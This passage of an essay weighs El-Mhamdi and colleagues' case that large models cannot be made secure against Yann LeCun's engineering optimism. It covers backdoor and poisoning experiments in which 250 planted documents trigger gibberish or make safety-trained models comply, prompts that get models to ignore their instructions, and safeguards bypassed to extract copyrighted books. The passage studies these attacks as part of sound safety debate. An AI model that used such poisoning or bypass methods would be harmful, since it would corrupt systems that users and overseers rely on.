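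The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, they again found that the number of harmful examples mattered far more than the number of harmless ones.

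This is a different threat from the one in the theorem. If each token counts as a user, a share of 0.00016 per cent gives an unavoidable error of less than two millionths of $\Delta$, which would shrink further as datasets grew. The theorem gives no reason to expect harm from so few documents. The nearest thing to a prediction is a warning, which the authors cut in 2023, about a "handful" of poisoned examples. That warning has held up fairly well, although 250 is more than a handful.

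The theorem's scenario is also plausible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker who tampered with Wikipedia could corrupt up to about 0.27 per cent of a typical training dataset. That is more than the 0.1 per cent in the 2022 paper's example.

More clean data dilutes a memorised passage, as Wei and colleagues found, but oddly it doesn't dilute a backdoor. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data for models of a fixed size. Perhaps a backdoor is easier to learn than a passage full of details, and nothing in ordinary text contradicts it.

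The experiment used models that were small by commercial standards and tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. A more complicated behaviour might need more documents. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that companies do before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

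The evidence supports the claim that models are currently vulnerable to poisoning. It does not establish a permanent trade-off, in which every effective defence would make the model less accurate, because this experiment did not measure how defences affect accuracy.

### The "alchemical" fixes

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the industry's usual remedies "alchemical". They took the word from Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher who compared his field to alchemy because its methods often work without anyone understanding why.

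They object to testing because there are far too many possible prompts. About 15 per cent of each day's Google searches are new, so testers cannot try everything that users will ask. A YouTube search for "climate change" brought up scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" brought up mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first would have approved the system. Repairs don't always last. After press coverage in 2018, developers corrected how translation software assigned genders to Turkish pronouns, but in 2021 the same fault turned up in Hungarian.

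El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on better data reduces harm, but a model that behaves well in most settings can still behave badly on unusual prompts. They have even less confidence in instructions placed before the user's prompt. The model processes these instructions as more text, which a user may be able to prompt it to ignore, and in a long conversation they can fall outside the text the model can read.

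The poisoning study supports the complaint about testing. Its backdoored models behaved normally on ordinary prompts, so they could easily have passed a standard evaluation. The study also showed that safety training can be poisoned. When Souly and colleagues put harmful examples into a dataset that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, the model learned to comply with some of them.

Filtering the training data helps, but it has gaps too. Google removed some personal information from the data for Gemma 2, but the model still memorised a detectable amount. Memorisation in the ordinary Gemma models has fallen with each generation, but Google credits this to changes in the models' design and training. Filters may also miss poison. *Winter Soldier*, a 2025 paper by Wassim Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and two others that Souly and colleagues cite, found that a model can learn a planted response from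 data that never contain it. Searching the data for that response would therefore not reveal the poison.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on safeguards in commercial products. The researchers tested four models in August and September 2025. Two reproduced 70 and 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel without any attempt by the researchers to bypass their safeguards, and the other two refused until the researchers bypassed theirs. Most tests on other books yielded 10 per cent or less of the text. The companies have all released newer models since, so these percentages describe only the 2025 models. A famous novel is also much easier to extract than a private email.

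All of these measures reduce harm, but none comes with a guarantee. How much that matters depends on the standard applied. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to treat large models like aircraft and medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling them. But regulators approve medicines based on trials, which are a form of testing, not mathematical proof. The better argument for requiring proofs is that models, unlike medicines, face attackers who look for the cases that testing missed.

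These fixes have been weak so far, but that does not establish a permanent trade-off. Ahmed and colleagues found that some companies' safeguards held up much better than others', so at least part of the problem in 2025 was how well each company had implemented them.

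## LeCun's case and the public disagreement in France

The uneven quality of companies' safeguards fits LeCun's view that AI safety is an engineering problem, which people solve by building systems, finding what goes wrong and improving them. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered before a turbojet had been built, but engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable.

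This approach works only if there is time between the first signs of trouble and a disaster. LeCun expects there will be, because he considers a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself far beyond human abilities very quickly, "utterly impossible". In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, one commenter thought those words too strong, but read LeCun's general position as the reasonable one of pushing ahead now and reconsidering if things look bleak.

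He is just as confident about the misuse of AI. He told The Hub that this danger is as old as tools, and that people have always had countermeasures. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he gave the example of email at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in 2026, saying that it brought spam and scams that engineers then dealt with.

These comparisons work best for faults that are easy to notice. A backdoor like the ones in the 2025 poisoning experiments has no visible effect until somebody types the right phrase, so its victims may find it before the engineers do. Better algorithms alone can't overcome the limit set by the poisoning theorem either, although checking who supplies the data would help. LeCun's turbojet example also helps his critics, because regulators certify jet engines before passengers fly with them, and the critics want the same for AI.

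### Objective-driven AI

LeCun doesn't expect engineers to reach safe human-level AI by repairing language models. He proposes a different design, objective-driven AI, whose central part is a world model. He described such a model in 2024 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*: given the state of the world at one moment and an action, it predicts the state at the next moment. If $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state and $a_t$ the action, then

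$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

A system with a good enough $f$ can try out a whole sequence of actions in prediction before it does anything. In a simplified version of LeCun's design, it then picks the sequence with the lowest total cost,

$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{safety}}(\hat{s}_t).$$

The task cost measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal. The safety cost is a heavy penalty for any predicted state that breaks a rule. Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink. The shortest route passes over a child's head, which would incur the penalty, so the robot takes another route. A developer who trains a language model to behave well has to hope that the training carries over to unusual requests. In LeCun's design the rules apply to every plan, whatever the user asked for, which is why he calls it more controllable.

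The hard part is learning $f$, and LeCun thinks text contains too little information for that. A language model trains on about $10^{13}$ tokens, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through vision, some fifty times as much. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more information than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that most of what people know comes from dealing with the physical world and never passes through language.

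But video is harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the pattern of a carpet that has not yet come into view. LeCun said that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to get systems to learn by predicting pixels, and called the result "a complete failure".

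His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the complete image or video into a list of numbers that describes it, and another does the same for a damaged copy. A third network, the predictor, is trained to predict the description of the original from the description of the copy. The description can leave out the carpet's pattern, so the predictor doesn't have to predict it. Prediction would be perfect but useless if every image got the same description, so the training method has to prevent this.

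Meta gave an early demonstration in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. Its researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of actions. In 65 to 80 per cent of trials, robot arms in laboratories new to the model picked up an object and put it where a picture showed it. The system planned much as LeCun proposes, but it judged possible actions only by how close the result would be to the goal picture, so the experiment tested the planning and not the safety rules. At VivaTech a year later, LeCun talked of "leapfrogging" the industry, but French Tech Journal reported no results from his new company.

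Even a finished system would be only as safe as its predictions are accurate. A planner searches for the plan that scores best, and it may choose a harmful one because the world model failed to predict the harm. Somebody also has to express harm as a number, which is manageable for the speed of a robot arm but much harder for a system that chooses what people read, as Hoang and El Mhamdi pointed out in 2019. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that no reliable solution to this problem exists, and that researchers may lack, above all, a large, secure database of human judgments about how such systems should behave.

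The impossibility argument also applies to the new design. El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that their reasoning extends beyond language, including to images from social media. A world model trained on internet video learns from the same kind of anonymous, varied and possibly malicious contributors. It might memorise less, since a JEPA leaves out detail, but nobody has measured this yet.

### Do errors accumulate?

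LeCun has also argued, in lectures since 2023, that nobody can make autoregressive language models reliable without a major redesign. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this is 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000.

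The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors cluster, because a model is more reliable on some subjects than on others. Suppose one answer in ten is on a subject where the model gets each token wrong with probability 0.1, and the model makes no errors on other subjects. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per token, but 90 per cent of the 100-token answers are correct.

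Recovery matters even more for long answers. Suppose a model that has gone wrong corrects itself with probability $r$ at each later token. In the long run, it is on the right track a fraction $r/(r+e)$ of the time. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 91 per cent, however long the answer gets. A model can't delete a token, but it can write "that was wrong" and start again, and models that work through a problem at length before answering often do this.

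LeCun could reply that $e$ should count only the errors from which the model never recovers. The formula would then be nearly true by definition, except that $e$ may vary from token to token. But $e$ would have to be measured, because there would no longer be any reason to think that it is as large as 1 per cent or that it stays the same as models improve.

The argument does apply to actions that nobody can undo, because noticing a mistake afterwards doesn't help. If an AI agent sends 200 emails and each has a one in a thousand chance of being a serious mistake, the chance that it makes no serious mistakes is only 82 per cent.

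### The "dead end"

LeCun is known for calling language models a "dead end". In July 2025 he clarified that he considers them useful, but a dead end on the way to human-level AI, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said they lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He also criticized them for spending a fixed amount of computation on every response, though this no longer accurately describes models that write out more working for harder problems. He repeated the warning to the New York Times in January 2026, according to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026).

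Later that year, language models solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Jaoua recounts in *L'IA tuera-t-elle les mathématiques?* that OpenAI proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, including one about singularities in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Long proofs also show how much the error argument depends on mistakes never being corrected. If each line had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and nobody could correct it, a 10,000-line proof would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But if a program checks each line and rejects the wrong ones, the model can try again until the proof is right. LeCun might fairly say that a language model with a checker is no longer just a language model. Still, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that language models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", which is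 hard to reconcile with what they did in 2026.

LeCun's claim about the physical world is better supported. A computer can check a proof because it is text, but there is no comparable way to check whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher properly. At VivaTech he granted that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, but insisted that there is "simply not a path" through them to human-level intelligence. His one dated forecast came at Davos in January 2025, when he said that better systems would probably replace today's language models within three to five years, according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025).

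### A moratorium or open models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask regulators to adopt a "presumption of non-compliance", which would treat a large model as violating rules such as Europe's data-protection regulation until its developer showed otherwise, even without evidence of a violation. Independent, well-funded agencies would certify models before companies could sell them. Their reason is that outsiders lack the money and data to prove that a secretive company has done something wrong. They also want a moratorium on large-scale deployment by governments and companies until developers can secure their models. It would cover any very large model trained mostly on varied user data, so it would also stop the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook.

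LeCun wants governments to regulate the products that companies put on the market. On Twitter he opposed rules that restrict research on models above a certain size or amount of computing power. This is closer to his critics' position than it sounds, because the moratorium is on deployment, and El Mhamdi and colleagues ask for more research, provided it puts security first.

They differ over how strict the standard should be. If certification required the privacy guarantee that El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider adequate, even Google's VaultGemma would fail, although it was built for privacy and is much less accurate as a result. Certification would amount to a ban on today's chatbots. LeCun considers that sort of caution harmful. He compared people who would block language models as too dangerous to the authorities who resisted the printing press, and called the attitude "medieval obscurantist".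 The comparison fits the spread of knowledge better than privacy, because a printer chooses what to print, while a model may reproduce a home address that nobody chose to publish.

The two positions conflict most directly over open models. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else", because a few companies would control what everyone reads. He therefore wants developers to publish their models, and at Meta he argued for the release of Llama 2. But once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone can deploy the model or search it for memorised data, and no regulator can recall it.

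El Mhamdi and his co-authors share the fear of concentration. They cite a proof by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others that whoever trains a model centrally can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. They conclude that people should build models in a fully decentralised and verifiable way.

LeCun now promotes Project Tapestry, which would use federated learning to build an open foundation for assistants from many cultures. In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. El Mhamdi's doctorate dealt with the weak point of such training, which is dishonest contributors. Tapestry's contributors might be easier to vet than anonymous internet users if they are national institutions. But the project exists to bring together people who differ, which makes a dishonest contributor harder to spot.

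### Facebook and the missing debate

LeCun's confidence in iteration was tested in March 2021, when the journalist Karen Hao published a long article in MIT Technology Review on how Facebook's algorithms spread misinformation. The Next Web (2021), in a piece very critical of LeCun, reported that he, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the article was "full of factual errors". He blamed cable news and talk radio for political polarisation in the United States, and argued that polarisation had fallen in many other countries where people used Facebook just as much.

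He also defended the company's record in Myanmar, where the government had spread hateful disinformation about the Rohingya minority. He said Facebook removed the fake accounts and hired Burmese-speaking moderators. When there was too much material for them, he said, it built a Burmese–English translation system so that others could help, while also developing software to detect hateful and violent speech in Burmese. Because Burmese data were scarce, it also developed detectors that work in any language with little training data. He conceded that this had not happened quickly enough "to prevent some bad things from happening in the meantime".

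That concession is central to the disagreement because Facebook improved its systems, as LeCun's approach predicts, but after people had suffered. El Mhamdi and his colleagues cite the Rohingya genocide as an example of why algorithms that spread disinformation threaten every country's security. They don't mention LeCun there, and El Mhamdi is not known to have replied to his posts.

No other direct exchange between the two men is known, in French or English. LeCun does argue with critics in public. When he urged AI scientists to speak up if they belonged to the "silent majority" who trust the technology, Yoshua Bengio answered him and the discussion drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. But LeCun stopped writing posts on X in December 2024, according to his home page, so one obvious place for a debate is gone.

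Despite their disagreement, El Mhamdi and LeCun are both critical of the idea of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). At a gathering at Polytechnique, where El Mhamdi teaches, LeCun dismissed the term, arguing that human intelligence is itself "quite specialized", HEC Paris reported. El Mhamdi co-wrote a 2025 paper against making AGI the goal of research.

### AI in the French press

French readers have had far more chances to hear LeCun than El Mhamdi. Le Point staged a debate between LeCun and the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the promises and dangers of AI. LeCun also had a formal role in French policy. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed him to a committee on generative AI with six months to propose changes to the national strategy, according to Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité* (2023). Its 15 members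 included people from Google and the French AI company Mistral, as well as a trade unionist and a law professor, but none of the eight people who wrote the impossibility paper. A few months earlier, those eight had asked scientists and journalists to watch for conflicts of interest in AI. El Mhamdi has little presence in French media. Polytechnique Insights, his institution's magazine, has a contributor page for him, but the dispute with Google reached the public through an American newspaper.

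Two studies suggest that the French press gave more room to AI's promoters than to its critics, although their coverage ends before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis analysed 13,795 articles published in nine national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022. He grouped words that often occur together and mapped the people and organisations that journalists mentioned most. Between 2016 and 2019, journalists mostly mentioned large technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. Government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups were the subject of 22.55 per cent of the text from those years.

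Half of the articles came from two business dailies, Les Échos and La Tribune, so industry's dominance partly reflects the choice of newspapers. The search terms were "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning", which would miss articles that mentioned only YouTube's "algorithm", the subject El Mhamdi cared about most in 2019. From 2020, newspapers on the left and centre-left wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while those on the right wrote more about the economy and innovation.

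Crépel (2023), in *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*, measured the tone of French media coverage of AI. His team collected 45,608 articles from 281 French sources between 2011 and the start of 2021, and trained software to label them. It labelled 32,447 as neutral, 8,900 as promising and 4,261 as critical. The software's labels matched those of human readers on 79 per cent of a test sample of 200 articles, but only about half of the articles it labelled critical really were. In that sample, the readers found 48 promising articles and 16 critical ones. The real ratio of promising to critical articles may therefore have been nearer three to one than two to one, though 16 articles are too few to be sure.

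Crépel also described earlier research on criticism of AI in British and American newspapers. About half of the critical articles were about robots that might dominate, replace or destroy people, usually in a distant future. The rest were about algorithms that filter, discriminate and amplify in the present. This split helps explain why LeCun and El Mhamdi rarely seem to be discussing the same thing, since LeCun spends much of his effort on the first kind of criticism and El Mhamdi has always made the second.

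Only a few scattered examples are available from the period since ChatGPT's release, and they point in different directions. In February 2025 the radio station France Culture subtitled a programme on strong AI "Paranoia", according to SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025). That June, Le Monde warned in *Pour la démocratie, l’électrochoc des technologies numériques* (2025) of manipulation through opaque systems controlled by a few technology giants, a fear that both men share. In October, Libération (2025) gave space to the philosopher Éric Sadin, who regards generative AI as a deeply worrying turning point for humanity. In February 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral and a member of the same committee as LeCun, told French journalists that American executives' warnings about superintelligence were mostly a distraction. He said the real danger in the near future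 was AI's influence on how people think and vote, which is close to what El Mhamdi and Hoang had written in 2019.
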